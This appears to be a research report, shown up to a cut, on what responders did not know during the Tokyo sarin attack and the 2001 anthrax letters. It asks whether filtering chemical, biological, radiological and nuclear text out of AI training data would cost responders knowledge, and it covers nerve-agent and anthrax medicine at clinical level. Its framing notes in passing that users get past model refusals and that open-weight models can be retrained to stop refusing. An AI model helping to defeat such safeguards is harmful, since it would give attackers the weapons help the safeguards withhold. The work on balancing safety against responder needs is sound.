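# What responders did not know in four chemical, biological and radiological attacks, and what it implies for filtered AI

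## What responders need to know, and what a hazard filter is

Companies that build AI language models have begun to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from their training data so that the models cannot help someone mount an attack. But the people who respond to attacks also need to know about the agents (the chemicals, germs and radioactive substances that cause the harm), and some of what they need may be in the same text. Do responders lose something they need when developers train models without it? "Responders" here means anyone who must act on an incident: paramedics, police officers, firefighters, hospital clinicians, laboratory workers and public health officials.

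Four attacks bear on the question. In 1995 members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. In 2001 letters containing anthrax spores passed through the United States mail. In 2006 Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer, was fatally poisoned in London with radioactive polonium-210. In 2018 a nerve agent from the Novichok group nearly killed Sergei Skripal, another former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Four months later it killed Dawn Sturgess, who had fallen ill in nearby Amesbury. AI played no part in any of these attacks. They are useful cases because almost none of the responders had encountered the agent before, and investigators later recorded in some detail who knew what and when.

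### Hazard filtering, and the disagreement about it

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Hazard filtering removes text about dangerous agents from that body before pretraining begins. At the AI company Anthropic, for example, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier (a program that sorts documents) to score each document for harmfulness, dropped those above a chosen threshold and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. A model trained this way is a filtered model, as distinct from one that has learned the material and then learned to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that most of the leading AI companies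 use some basic form of filtering. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, examined the public statements of several developers and found no precise account of what data they had filtered, or how much.

The case for filtering is that other safeguards are weak. Users find wordings that get past a model's refusals, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose internal parameters have been published, can retrain it to stop refusing. The research group EleutherAI, which trained several filtered models with partners, argues in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that a model that never learned the dangerous material is of little use to an attacker even with every safeguard removed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose AI systems can supply detailed information relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and major developers added safeguards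 to some recent models because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The report also describes the size of the overall increase in risk as substantially uncertain.

Critics reply that the same text is often both dangerous and useful. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) point out that hazardous knowledge shares vocabulary, concepts and causal structure with the harmless expertise around it, and they object that filtering permanently destroys content with legitimate uses. They have a reason to stress this drawback, because they are promoting a rival method that trains on the hazardous material and teaches the model to withhold what it learned. Still, people who favour filtering accept much of the premise. Chen and colleagues call it an open question how precisely filtering can target harmful information when some of it also serves legitimate work, and O'Brien and colleagues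 say they did not try to settle where the boundary should lie. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a broader survey, warns that suppressing all such capabilities could impede medicine, public health and defensive research.

EleutherAI itself suggests a possible compromise, in which the model's training data is still filtered but trusted users can connect the model to a database of the sensitive material. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes an existing scheme of vetted access for life scientists, though that scheme loosens the safeguards on a finished model and does not involve filtered data. It is open to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. A research institute can arrange that in advance, but a district hospital probably will not have done so when its first nerve-agent patient arrives on a Sunday afternoon.

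### Five kinds of missing knowledge

"They did not know what it was" can describe several situations, and a filter matters in only some of them. So it helps to sort the gaps in responders' knowledge into five kinds.

- Recognition is knowing what the signs suggest: that pinpoint pupils and failing breath can mean a nerve agent as well as heroin.
- Identification is knowing which test names the agent: that a blood test can show whether a nerve agent has blocked a particular enzyme.
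- Management is knowing how to treat the patient and protect everyone else: which antidote to give, and what to wear while giving it.
- Situational facts concern the event and not the agent: that the unconscious man on the bench once spied for Britain, or that a letter passed through a certain sorting office.
- Some knowledge nobody yet had: a year after the anthrax letters, investigators still could not say whether a person's age or occupation independently affected the risk of infection.

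The first three kinds are agent-specific knowledge, which a hazard filter might remove. The filter would not affect most situational facts. The route of a letter was in no training text, and Skripal's past was in published accounts that there is no obvious reason for a filter aimed at weapons to remove. No model could have learned the fifth kind from text, because nobody had written it down.

These kinds of knowledge overlap in practice, which affects who gets the credit. *Novichok agents*, a review by toxicologists, attributes the Skripals' survival to their clinicians' diagnostic skill and concludes that doctors must recognise the signs of nerve-agent poisoning. But the *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (2025), from the public inquiry chaired by Lord Hughes, records that the intensive care consultant and the police had each looked up Skripal's name on the internet. What they found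 informed the treatment, so the diagnosis rested partly on a situational fact.

### The medicine behind the cases

Nerve agents are organophosphorus chemicals, as are many insecticides. Nerves signal to muscles, glands and other nerves by releasing acetylcholine, which an enzyme called acetylcholinesterase normally clears away so that each signal ends. A nerve agent blocks the enzyme, so acetylcholine builds up and the signals do not stop. The pupils shrink, the eyes and mouth run, fluid fills the airways, muscles twitch and then weaken, and the patient may have seizures or fall into a coma. The heart may slow down or speed up, because acetylcholine acts on two sets of receptors. *Seizure and Status Epilepticus in Human Organophosphate Poisoning*, a clinical review, lists a slow heartbeat among the effects of one set and a fast heartbeat among the effects of the other. Most patients who die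 do so because they can no longer breathe.

A toxidrome is a group of signs that together point to one class of poison. Scottish Intensive Care's *Toxidromes* notes that it is most useful when the patient cannot communicate or nobody knows the history. Nerve agents produce the cholinergic toxidrome, named after acetylcholine. Heroin and fentanyl produce the opioid toxidrome, which consists of pinpoint pupils, weak breathing and a reduced level of consciousness. A patient with severe nerve-agent poisoning can show all three of these signs, even though the two kinds of poison work by different mechanisms. *Public health and medical preparedness for mass casualties from the deliberate release*, a paper on synthetic opioids as weapons, warns that this overlap can make it hard to choose the right treatment.

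Streaming secretions, twitching and seizures suggest a nerve agent, but not every patient has every sign, and an ambulance crew may see opioid overdoses every week without seeing a nerve agent case in a career. Hughes judged that opioid poisoning was the obvious first hypothesis at Salisbury. The mistake matters because naloxone reverses an opioid but does nothing against a nerve agent. Clinicians treat nerve agent poisoning with atropine, to blunt the effects of the excess acetylcholine, and a drug such as pralidoxime, to free the enzyme if they can give it in time. Some nerve agents block the enzyme irreversibly, and expert witnesses told the inquiry that Novichoks are probably among them.

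Even a correctly identified toxidrome narrows the cause only to a class of agents. CHEMM, a United States government website on chemical emergencies, lists insecticides and nerve agents under the same cholinergic heading, but warns that they can differ radically in potency and are managed differently. It adds that infants and young children often show only neurological signs, so the full textbook set of signs may not appear. The next step is a cholinesterase test, a blood test that shows whether something has inhibited the enzyme. A positive result makes a nerve agent likely but does not prove it, because pesticides can also inhibit the enzyme. A specialist laboratory has to look for an agent's chemical traces to identify it.

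Anthrax is a disease caused by a bacterium that can survive for long periods as a spore. Spores that enter through the skin cause a sore. Inhaled spores cause a far more dangerous illness, which is easy to mistake for influenza in its first days. According to *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (2002), the letters of 2001 caused 22 cases, eleven of the skin form and eleven of the inhaled form, and five people with the inhaled form died. Investigators could estimate the delay between exposure and first symptoms for six postal workers, and it was four to six days. The strain was susceptible to the common antibiotics penicillin, ciprofloxacin and doxycycline. But a doctor was unlikely to have any reason to think of anthrax, since the last inhaled case in the United States before 2001 was in 1976.

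Polonium-210 is hard to detect in a patient. It emits alpha particles, which lose their energy so fast that a few centimetres of air or the dead outer layer of the skin will stop them. It therefore does little damage outside the body, but once someone has swallowed it, the particles deposit all their energy in the surrounding tissue. Because they never leave the body, a radiation counter held over the patient registers almost nothing. Hospital instruments generally detect more penetrating radiation, mainly gamma rays, and polonium-210 emits only about one gamma ray in every hundred thousand decays. To find it, a laboratory must test urine or another sample specifically for alpha particles, and someone has to think to request that test.

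### Where responders turn for help

No hospital keeps an expert on every agent. Clinicians faced with a puzzling poisoning can telephone a poison centre, which is staffed by toxicology specialists. They can also send samples to a reference laboratory, which can identify agents that a hospital laboratory cannot. In the United States in 2001, designated laboratories screened suspect cultures with a standard procedure and confirmed them with a second, more demanding one. Military and defence scientists have much of the remaining expertise. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory at Porton Down, which happens to be near Salisbury, advised the doctors treating the Skripals.

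Responders can also draw on what others have written. Doctors who treat rare poisonings publish case reports, and most physicians will only ever encounter such cases by reading about them. Courses condense this experience into checklists. One for military medical staff, *Introduction to Treating Patients Exposed to Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN)*, teaches a rapid check of consciousness, respiration, eyes, secretions and skin, and where to find vetted reference material. Colleagues can help too, sometimes by luck. A microbiologist at Salisbury's hospital, for example, had some training in such incidents and could advise on protective clothing. Anyone can also search the open internet.

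Nearly all of these sources help only if someone already suspects enough to ask. A laboratory, for example, will not usually test a patient for a nerve agent if the patient arrives labelled as an overdose. Alerts are the exception. In 2001 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, sent descriptions of the disease and advice on treatment to clinicians who had not asked for them. But an alert can go out only after someone has recognised a first case.

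### Three intervals and a separate question

This report compares the cases using three intervals. Time to suspicion runs from the first patient's contact with care until a responder first considers the right class of agent. Time to identification starts at the same moment and ends when a laboratory result identifies the agent or its class. Time to front line runs from when someone, anywhere, has the needed knowledge until the people treating patients or protecting others receive it.

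The intervals can differ widely. In Salisbury, a police officer with specialist training suspected organophosphate poisoning on the evening of the Sunday the Skripals collapsed, but the test result pointing to it came at about four o'clock on Tuesday morning. The measurements are also less exact than clock times suggest, because a suspicion, unlike a laboratory result, often has no recorded time and survives only in the memory of the person who had it. The witnesses at Hughes's public hearings spoke more than six years after the event.

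Whether a delay did harm depends on what responders would have done had they known sooner and whether that would have changed the outcome, which the intervals alone do not show. Sturgess suffered irreversible brain damage from a cardiac arrest even though paramedics arrived promptly, so a faster diagnosis might not have helped her. A detective who entered Skripal's house in protective clothing became seriously ill. Hughes found that colleagues could have given more emphasis to the trained officer's concerns, but he was not satisfied that doing so would have led them to take greater precautions.

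For anthrax, the answer depends on the patients. All nine people in the first cluster had fallen ill before a laboratory first identified the bacterium on 3 October 2001. An earlier warning could have improved their treatment, but it could have prevented their illness only if it had come weeks sooner. The next two letters were postmarked 9 October, and the people they infected fell ill after the country knew that anthrax was present.

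## The Tokyo subway sarin attack, 1995

At about 8 a.m. on Monday 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in train cars on three lines of the Tokyo subway. *Ex-ER Doctor Recalls Fear Treating Victims in 1995 Sarin Attack* (Jiji Press, 2025) reports 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured. Accounts written in 1995 give ten or twelve deaths.

This was Japan's second sarin attack. On 27 June 1994 the cult had released the same agent in the city of Matsumoto, northwest of Tokyo, and poisoned about 600 people. The review *What lessons can we learn from the Japanese sarin attacks?* (2005) reports that seven people died outside hospital and that all 58 patients admitted to hospital recovered. So by March 1995 some Japanese doctors had treated sarin patients and had almost finished writing up what they had learned, but different doctors received the patients in Tokyo.

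The fullest accounts of that morning come from St. Luke's International Hospital, which received more patients than any other hospital in the area. It is about 400 metres from Tsukiji, one of the affected stations. *The Tokyo Subway Sarin Attack* (Okumura, Suzuki and colleagues, 1998) reconstructs the work of the ambulance service and the flow of information. Shinichi Ishimatsu, who was deputy head of the hospital's emergency department at the time of the attack, wrote a memoir in 2024, *聖路加国際病院 石松 伸一院長の手記*. The memoir is the better guide to what a doctor was thinking at each point, but he wrote it almost thirty years later. He also co-wrote the 1998 paper, so the two accounts are not independent.

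### From an explosion to a poison

The Tokyo fire department, which runs the city's ambulances, received its first emergency call at 8:09. Within an hour, calls had come from 15 subway stations. The department sent ambulances to each station separately, and Okumura and colleagues report that nobody in the control centre yet realised that all the calls had one cause.

At 8:16 the fire department telephoned St. Luke's about what seemed to be an explosion and fire at Kayabacho station, and asked how many severely injured people the hospital could accept. Ishimatsu said four or five. He asked the night staff to stay on and prepared for burns and blast injuries.

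At about 8:25 a receptionist told him that three people had walked in with sore eyes. He asked them to wait, reasoning that anyone who could walk was probably not badly hurt and that the serious cases would arrive any minute. They were the hospital's first sarin patients. He still regrets not stopping to ask why three people had come in together with sore eyes.

The first ambulance came at about 8:40. The patient was short of breath and had sore eyes, but had no wounds and did not smell of burning. When Ishimatsu asked the crew about the explosion, they said they had not been inside the station and did not know. They had found many people lying outside and had picked up the one who looked worst. Ishimatsu now thought of tear gas, because criminals often used tear-gas sprays at the time. Then a passing motorist brought in a patient whose heart had stopped, which tear gas would not explain.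 A third patient, who was still breathing when getting into a fire department car, arrived in the same condition.

He had discarded two wrong explanations by looking at the patients soon after the first ambulance arrived. Knowing more toxicology would not have corrected the belief that there had been an explosion, because that was a mistake about the event. But a doctor who had nerve agents in mind might have checked the pupils of the three patients with sore eyes at 8:25.

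After that, patients arrived too fast for staff to stop and think. Tetsu Okumura, who was working in the emergency room, told Jiji Press that he had felt as if he were being dragged into a bottomless pit. Most patients made their own way to St. Luke's. Of the 498 whose transport Okumura and colleagues tabulated, 174 walked, 120 took taxis and only 35 came by ambulance. At around 9:30 the hospital's director, Shigeaki Hinohara, cancelled all routine surgery and outpatient care and sent all available staff to help. Patients filled the 80 empty beds, then a hall also used for worship, then the waiting areas and the space in front of the escalators. Ohbu, Yamashina and colleagues, in *Sarin Poisoning on Tokyo Subway*, count 641 patients that day.

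### The wrong name and the right one

The fire department had specialist teams for chemical accidents, with their own analysers. About two hours after the attack, it told hospitals that the poison was acetonitrile, an industrial solvent. The Los Angeles Times (1995) attributed the first identification to the police that day, but Okumura and colleagues and Ishimatsu, who received the message, all name the fire department.

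Ishimatsu did not believe that a solvent was the cause, because he had seen solvent poisoning and these patients looked quite different. Their eyes hurt, their vision had gone dark, they were struggling to breathe and some felt sick. Their symptoms were much more like those of organophosphate pesticide poisoning, which he had often treated at a previous job in an emergency centre. But the patients lacked the petrol-like smell he associated with those pesticides. He decided to give atropine without knowing the cause, because it would help with the narrowed pupils and the drooling.

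This is the first record of anyone at St. Luke's suspecting the right class of agent, and the suspicion came from experience with farm chemicals. The same experience also made him hesitate, because the smell he expected was absent. That smell comes from pesticide products, so its absence was not evidence against a nerve agent.

The fire department's acetonitrile message seems to have done little harm at St. Luke's, although Ishimatsu recalls that some of the staff believed it. Its effect elsewhere is harder to judge. The body breaks acetonitrile down into cyanide, so a doctor who trusted the message might well have used a cyanide antidote. A Japanese bibliography of sarin poisoning, *サリン中毒文献*, lists a case report by Saito and colleagues on a sarin patient for whom a cyanide antidote kit seemed to work. So at least one patient received treatment meant for a different poison, but it is uncertain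 whether the fire department's message was the reason.

The police had meanwhile closed off the stations, collected samples and begun their own analysis. They used a gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, which separates a mixture into its components and records a characteristic pattern for each. At around 11:00 they matched one pattern to the entry for sarin in an American reference database. Okumura and colleagues write that the hospitals, and even the fire department, learned this result from the television news rather than directly.

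### What 210 hospitals knew

St. Luke's was not unusual in this. *Information Disorder in Hospitals During the Tokyo Sarin Attack in 1995* (Shirakawa, Ochi et al., 1997) reports questionnaire results from 210 hospitals and clinics on the information they received and gave out that day. Of these, 145 first learned the poison's name from the police chief's televised announcement at 11:00.

The paper gives that figure as 73%, but 145 out of 210 is 69%. Its other percentages do fit a total of 210, so the 73% may be a slip, or about a dozen facilities may have left that question blank. Either way, more than two-thirds of the facilities learned the name from television.

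Shirakawa and colleagues add that these facilities had already begun treating patients for organophosphate poisoning. That cannot be true of all 145, because only 106 of the 210 had seen a patient before the announcement. But for hospitals that had patients by then, it agrees with what happened at St. Luke's, where doctors who had never seen a nerve agent recognised its class from the signs and started treatment.

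Only 19 of the 210 facilities had any medical document on sarin poisoning on hand. Half of the hospitals that admitted more than 50 casualties had previously seen no more than a few cases of acute organophosphate poisoning.

Inoue and Makita (1994) reviewed sarin's toxicity and treatment in *サリン*, published in a Fukuoka medical journal in September 1994, three months after the Matsumoto attack and six months before the Tokyo attack. Few emergency departments in Tokyo probably had a copy, and in 1995 a doctor with a corridor full of patients could not simply search for it.

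### Who contacted whom

Two groups with knowledge that St. Luke's lacked got in touch with the hospital that morning, one in person and one by telephone.

Doctors and nurses from the Self-Defense Forces Central Hospital, a military hospital, arrived at around 10:30. One of the doctors had brought a handout from a lecture on chemical weapons, which said that pralidoxime (known to Japanese doctors as PAM) works against sarin. A doctor would not normally bring such a handout to an explosion, so somebody at the military hospital was probably considering chemical weapons well before the police had their result. Ishimatsu mentions the handout only after describing the police announcement, so the name of the antidote may have been in the building for an hour before he heard it.

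At around 11:00 Nobuo Yanagisawa, director of the university hospital at Shinshu, telephoned Hinohara. His hospital's doctors had treated patients from Matsumoto, and he said that the cause was probably sarin because the symptoms were the same. He offered to fax a summary of the earlier patients' treatment. According to *Recognize the Importance of Partner Communications*, a training text from the US emergency management agency FEMA, a physician with experience of sarin, evidently Yanagisawa or a colleague, had recognised the symptoms on television. He was about 100 miles away and had not seen any of the Tokyo patients in person.

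Yanagisawa (2004), in *サリン事件の教訓*, recalls faxing hospitals in Tokyo information on diagnosis, signs of severe cases, treatment and prognosis. He could do this quickly because the official report on the Matsumoto attack was about to be published. Yamagata (2021), in *地下鉄サリン事件２６年 失われる記録 "次"への備えは*, a commentary for the broadcaster NHK, writes that the report existed because the university, the local medical association and the city had agreed immediately after the Matsumoto attack to preserve the treatment records in case something similar happened again. *Sarin poisoning in Matsumoto, Japan* (Morita, Yanagisawa and colleagues, 1995), which presented the clinical findings, appeared in the *Lancet* only on 29 July, four months after the subway attack.

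Accounts differ on how much the call from Shinshu mattered. Yamagata credits it with getting the antidote to patients quickly, and FEMA describes the outside physician's expertise as probably lifesaving. Ishimatsu's account suggests the call made less difference, at least at his own hospital. He had already started atropine, the call came at about the same time as the police result, and he learned about pralidoxime from the military doctor. Hospitals without a visiting military doctor may have gained more from the faxes.

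Hospitals could also ask a poison centre, but Japan had only two. Shirakawa and colleagues found that 73 of the 210 facilities asked the Japan Poison Information Center for advice on the day, and that its telephone lines were constantly busy for several hours. The center was still the main source of treatment advice, followed by medical colleges. In all, 157 facilities received such advice from outside, mostly by fax. Other hospitals also rang St. Luke's to ask what it was doing, and its staff told them they were using atropine and pralidoxime.

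### What the signs allowed and what waited for the name

Doctors could do a good deal for these patients without knowing that the poison was sarin. Someone who has stopped breathing needs ventilation whatever the cause. Pinpoint pupils and heavy secretions justify atropine, which works the same way against a pesticide as against a nerve agent. *The Sarin Disaster in Tokyo* (Rutting, Henmi and colleagues, 1995) reports pinpoint pupils in every victim with significant exposure, which made the class of poison fairly easy to recognize once someone had thought of it. Many patients also had very low results on cholinesterase tests.

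But atropine blocks only one of the two sets of receptors on which acetylcholine acts, and it does nothing for the muscles, so the patients' muscles at St. Luke's kept twitching. Pralidoxime might help, but Ishimatsu hesitated to use it because he knew it could worsen poisoning with some organophosphates. He knew of no published case in which a doctor had given it for sarin, and the doctors in Matsumoto had not used it.

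Doctors therefore did not give pralidoxime until sarin had been identified. Those at St. Luke's gave it only after they had also received the military handout and a doctor in intensive care had asked to try it on a patient whose twitching would not stop. Ishimatsu agreed, thinking that he might have to give up medicine if it went wrong. The intensive care doctor later called to say that the twitching had stopped. One patient's improvement does not prove that a drug works, but it suggests that the drug had not come too late for this patient.

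The sources disagree about when antidote treatment began. FEMA says it started after the television news, about two and a half hours after the first patient. That fits Ishimatsu's account of when he gave pralidoxime, but he had given atropine earlier. Okumura, Takasu and colleagues report in a 1995 abstract that patients received both drugs within three hours of exposure, which would mean by about 11:00, but Ishimatsu remembers hearing the police announcement only after 11:30. The abstract was written much closer to the event, so he may remember the order of events correctly but be wrong about the times. Another doctor apparently gave pralidoxime even sooner, since the bibliography of sarin papers includes a report by Nozaki and colleagues of a patient in whom very early pralidoxime was strikingly effective.

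Of the 210 facilities in the survey, 156 had no pralidoxime, an antidote to sarin. Tokyo hospitals used the drug only for pesticide poisoning and had little reason to stock it. St. Luke's had seven ampoules left over from a patient the year before. When its chief pharmacist called for more, someone from a drug wholesaler took the company's Nagoya stock to Tokyo by bullet train, collecting more from local branches at stops along the way. In most hospitals, then, a correct diagnosis at nine o'clock would have led to an earlier order for the drug, but not to immediate treatment with it.

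### Vapour from the patients' clothes

Sarin evaporated from the patients' clothing into the air their rescuers breathed. Nobody decontaminated the victims at the stations. The fire department sent out 1,364 ambulance staff, and 135 of them developed symptoms and needed hospital treatment. Okumura and colleagues report that most of the 135 began to feel ill while driving patients to hospital, in ordinary work clothes and with the windows shut.

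Inside St. Luke's, more than 20% of the staff also had some physical symptom, according to Ohbu and colleagues. The worst place was the chapel, where half of the staff who had treated patients reported symptoms in a later survey. It had no windows and poor ventilation, and the hospital had sent relatively serious cases there because it had long benches. At a university hospital elsewhere in the city, 13 of the 15 doctors in the emergency room noticed symptoms at the same time while resuscitating two patients. *Secondary exposure of medical staff to sarin vapor in the emergency room* (1995) reports that eleven had dim vision, eight had runny noses, four had tight chests or trouble breathing, and six needed atropine. Their colleagues aired the room and sealed up the patients' belongings, and none of the doctors noticed any worsening after that.

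This danger was not new either. *Sarin poisoning of a rescue team in the Matsumoto sarin incident in Japan* reports that 18 of the 52 rescuers at Matsumoto fell ill, but it was not published until 1997, two years after the Tokyo attack.

Some of this harm was clearly due to ignorance. Once Ishimatsu knew that the agent was sarin, he had patients take off their coats, hats and scarves, and staff sealed the clothes in plastic bags. The fire department told ambulance crews to drive with the windows open only after crews had begun to fall ill. Neither measure needed equipment or permission, and both could have started before nine o'clock if somebody had known to ask. Ignorance also partly explains the choice of the hall. The hospital could not have added windows, but it could have put the sickest patients somewhere else.

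Other failures would have remained even if responders had known the agent's name. The ambulance crews had no respiratory protection and would still have needed 1,364 masks. The stations had no mobile showers. The armed forces could help only if the local government asked and the prime minister consented, and when they arrived they decontaminated the stations and trains but not the victims. According to FEMA, about forty minutes passed before the police ordered rescuers entering the subway to wear gas masks. Someone in the police therefore took the threat of poison gas seriously by around nine o'clock, about two hours before the laboratory result, but ambulance crews and emergency doctors went on working unprotected.

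The recommendations that followed were largely about buildings and supplies. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack*, Part 2 (1998), a report by doctors on the hospital's response, recommends that every Japanese hospital prepare a decontamination area, keep protective suits and masks, and plan the ventilation of treatment areas when the building is designed. A later review, *The Tokyo subway sarin attack: lessons learned* (Okumura, Hisaoka and colleagues, 2005), begins its list with an adequate supply of protective equipment.

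The law caused a more serious problem for patients who could not breathe. Each ambulance crew included one technician trained to open a patient's airway with a special tube or a mask that sits over the larynx. By law, the technician needed a doctor's permission for every such procedure and could not pass a tube into the windpipe at all. Crews got permission by radio from a doctor at the control centre, but that morning the volume of messages overwhelmed the centre and they lost contact with the doctor. As a result, no patient received one of these airway devices before reaching hospital. One patient got an intravenous line, because a doctor happened to be at the scene.

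### The three intervals and what the delay cost

The times below are for St. Luke's and start with the three patients with sore eyes. Ambulance crews must have met their first patients a little earlier, so the intervals for the city as a whole probably began some minutes before these. Another hospital may also have suspected an organophosphate sooner.

| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
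| Time to suspicion | First walk-in patients, about 8:25 | Ishimatsu thinks of organophosphates, apparently before 10:30 | Up to about two hours |
| Time to identification | First walk-in patients, about 8:25 | Police match the sample to sarin, about 11:00 | About two and a half hours |
| Time to front line: the agent's name | Police result, about 11:00 | Television news; Ishimatsu hears of it after 11:30 | Half an hour or a little more |
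| Time to front line: experience of treating sarin | Matsumoto, June 1994 | Shinshu's call, about 11:00 | Almost nine months |

The time to identification could be shorter than this, because a hospital laboratory may have found low cholinesterase in a patient's blood before the police finished their analysis. The nine months in the last row is much longer than the other times because it includes the months before the attack, when nobody in Tokyo needed the information. The information arrived three hours after the attack.

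The delay probably made little difference to most patients. Ishimatsu counts 640 patients (Ohbu and colleagues count 641), 528 of whom went home after observation. Okumura, Takasu and colleagues report in the 1995 abstract that 95% had recovered and left hospital within two to four days.

The patients in most danger were the five who arrived at St. Luke's in cardiac or respiratory arrest. Ohbu and colleagues report that three recovered completely and two died. One of the two never responded to resuscitation. The other responded but had severe brain damage from lack of oxygen and died on the 23rd day. An earlier laboratory result would not have given that patient oxygen on the way to hospital, but a technician with an airway device might have. Okumura and colleagues believe that more patients might have survived if the law had let technicians act without a doctor's approval, though they also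 warn that a badly placed tube can be dangerous.

No hospital could have saved some of the victims. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Kazumasa Takahashi, the deputy station master at Kasumigaseki, removed a leaking package with his hands shortly after 8:00. He was dead by 9:23. A warning would have had to come before that morning to help him.

It is less certain how many others were like him. A preliminary count by Rutting and colleagues placed nine of ten deaths at the scene, in which case better hospital treatment could have saved very few lives. But *Sarin experiences in Japan* (Yanagisawa, Morita and Nakajima, 2006) reports only two deaths at the stations. If that is right, most of those who died left the stations alive, or at least had not been pronounced dead there, and better care on the way to hospital and after arrival could have mattered more.

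All 58 patients admitted to hospital in Matsumoto recovered, and if Ishimatsu is right, they did so without pralidoxime. The comparison is rough because they may have been less severely poisoned than the worst cases in Tokyo, so it cannot show that the drug was unnecessary. But it makes it hard to argue that, among people who reached hospital in Tokyo still breathing, many died because they had to wait until late morning for pralidoxime. There is a stronger case that earlier knowledge would have prevented harm to the staff, who could have bagged the clothes and opened the windows two hours sooner.

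## The first anthrax patients, 2001

In Tokyo, thousands of people fell ill on one morning, so it was clear that something had happened. The first anthrax letters, postmarked 18 September 2001, made nine people ill over ten days in New York, New Jersey and Florida, most of whom had little connection to each other. Seven had skin anthrax, and laboratories confirmed none of these cases until after a Florida hospital had diagnosed a man with inhaled anthrax.

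The letters caused 22 cases of anthrax, five of them fatal. GAO's *Bioterrorism* (2003), in which Congress's auditors reviewed the public health response, places seven of the 11 skin cases in New York City and four in New Jersey. Of the 11 inhaled cases, five were in and around Washington, two each in Florida and New Jersey, and one each in New York City and Connecticut.

### Sores that looked like spider bites

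Skin anthrax starts as a small spot, which blisters and then breaks down into an ulcer with a black scab. It often itches but usually does not hurt. *Anthrax* (Kaye and Bush, 2018) lists boils, cat-scratch disease and spider bites among the conditions a doctor must distinguish from it. The black scab is the most distinctive sign, but it takes days to form.

The youngest patient was a seven-month-old boy. His mother took him to her workplace at the television network ABC on 28 September, and the next day he had a swollen, weeping sore on his left arm. Doctors gave him intravenous antibiotics. When the sore became an ulcer with a black scab, they attributed it to a spider bite. He became anaemic, his platelet count fell, and he needed intensive care. According to *Investigation of Anthrax Associated with Intentional Exposure* (2001), a bulletin from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention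 (CDC), his doctors first considered anthrax on 12 October, after officials had announced another case in the city. CDC then found anthrax DNA in blood that the hospital had taken on 2 October. A test could have identified the disease ten days sooner, but nobody had a reason to request one. The bulletin also notes that doctors lacked a good description of anthrax in infants, so even a well-read paediatrician would have had to rely on adult cases.

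The other patient in the city was a 38-year-old assistant to a news anchor at NBC, who had handled a letter containing powder. A sore appeared on her chest on 25 September. On 1 October a clinician found it to be about five centimetres long, very swollen and painless, and took fluid from it. The laboratory saw no bacteria in the fluid and could not grow any, so routine testing did not point to anthrax. The clinician prescribed ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic that works against anthrax. The bulletin does not explain the choice, so it is unclear whether the clinician already suspected the disease. The diagnosis came from a piece of skin sent to CDC after the scab had formed.

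Kaye and Bush count four people in New York whose doctors had treated them for sores that were identified as anthrax only after the Florida diagnosis. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* gives dates for the two New Jersey patients, both postal workers, but not what their doctors first thought. The dates for all seven early skin patients are below.

| Patient | Fell ill | Laboratory diagnosis | Days between |
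|---|---|---|---|
| New York Post employee, 31 | 22 September | 19 October | 27 |
| NBC anchor's assistant, 38 | 25 September | 12 October | 17 |
| Postal mechanic, New Jersey, 39 | 26 September | 18 October | 22 |
| Mail carrier, New Jersey, 45 | 28 September | 18 October | 20 |
| NBC intern, 23 | 28 September | 12 October | 14 |
| Infant who visited ABC | 29 September | 15 October | 16 |
| CBS anchor's assistant, 27 | 1 October | 18 October | 17 |

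Investigators classed three of the seven (the New York Post employee, the mechanic and the intern) as suspected cases, because only one laboratory test supported each diagnosis. The true number of skin cases may be higher than 11. The same paper notes that doctors may have treated some people for infected spider bites without taking samples.

### Six hours in a Florida hospital

Robert Stevens, a 63-year-old photo editor at the tabloid publisher American Media, reached the emergency room of JFK Medical Center, near Palm Beach, at 2:15 a.m. on Tuesday 2 October. He was feverish, vomiting and confused. The doctor on duty correctly diagnosed bacterial meningitis and started antibiotics, but did not yet know which bacterium was responsible. The Seattle Times' *How Florida doctors diagnosed anthrax* (2001), based on interviews with Stevens's doctors about two weeks later, gives the fullest timeline.

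Nearly five hours later Randall Wolff, who ran the emergency department, came on shift and found Stevens having convulsions. He took a sample of spinal fluid, which should be clear. It was cloudy, and *Index Case of Fatal Inhalational Anthrax Due to Bioterrorism* (Bush, Abrams and colleagues, 2001) reports that it was full of white blood cells. At about 7:30 the hospital examined it with a Gram stain, a routine dye test that shows the shape of bacteria and sorts them into two broad groups by colour. The bacteria were blue and rectangular, like boxcars. Most bacteria that are blue under this stain are round, so the shape suggested the genus *Bacillus*, which includes the anthrax bacterium and about 50 rarer or less serious possibilities.

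Larry Bush, an infectious-disease specialist, came in from home and looked at the slide. By 8:15 he had told a laboratory technologist, "This could be anthrax." He and Wolff then avoided the word for most of the day because they feared starting a panic. Bush asked the hospital's regional laboratory for tests that would support or rule out anthrax, without naming the disease. At 3 p.m. the laboratory reported that the bacteria matched anthrax in most respects, which narrowed the possibilities to about half a dozen. Bush called the county health director, Jean Malecki, and the specimen went to the state laboratory in Jacksonville.

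Investigators date the first identification of anthrax to Wednesday 3 October. That afternoon, one of the state laboratory's two tests was inconclusive, so staff repeated it. A genetic test had confirmed anthrax by 8:20 on Thursday morning, and officials announced the case the same day. Stevens died on Friday.

### Why the diagnosis came so quickly

The doctors at JFK knew anthrax only from textbooks, as almost any American doctor would have. Kaye and Bush credit the diagnosis to Bush's old-fashioned habit of looking at slides in person. Bush co-wrote that account, but *Public Health in the Time of Bioterrorism* (Perkins, Popovic and Yeskey, 2002) also attributes the diagnosis to his alertness.

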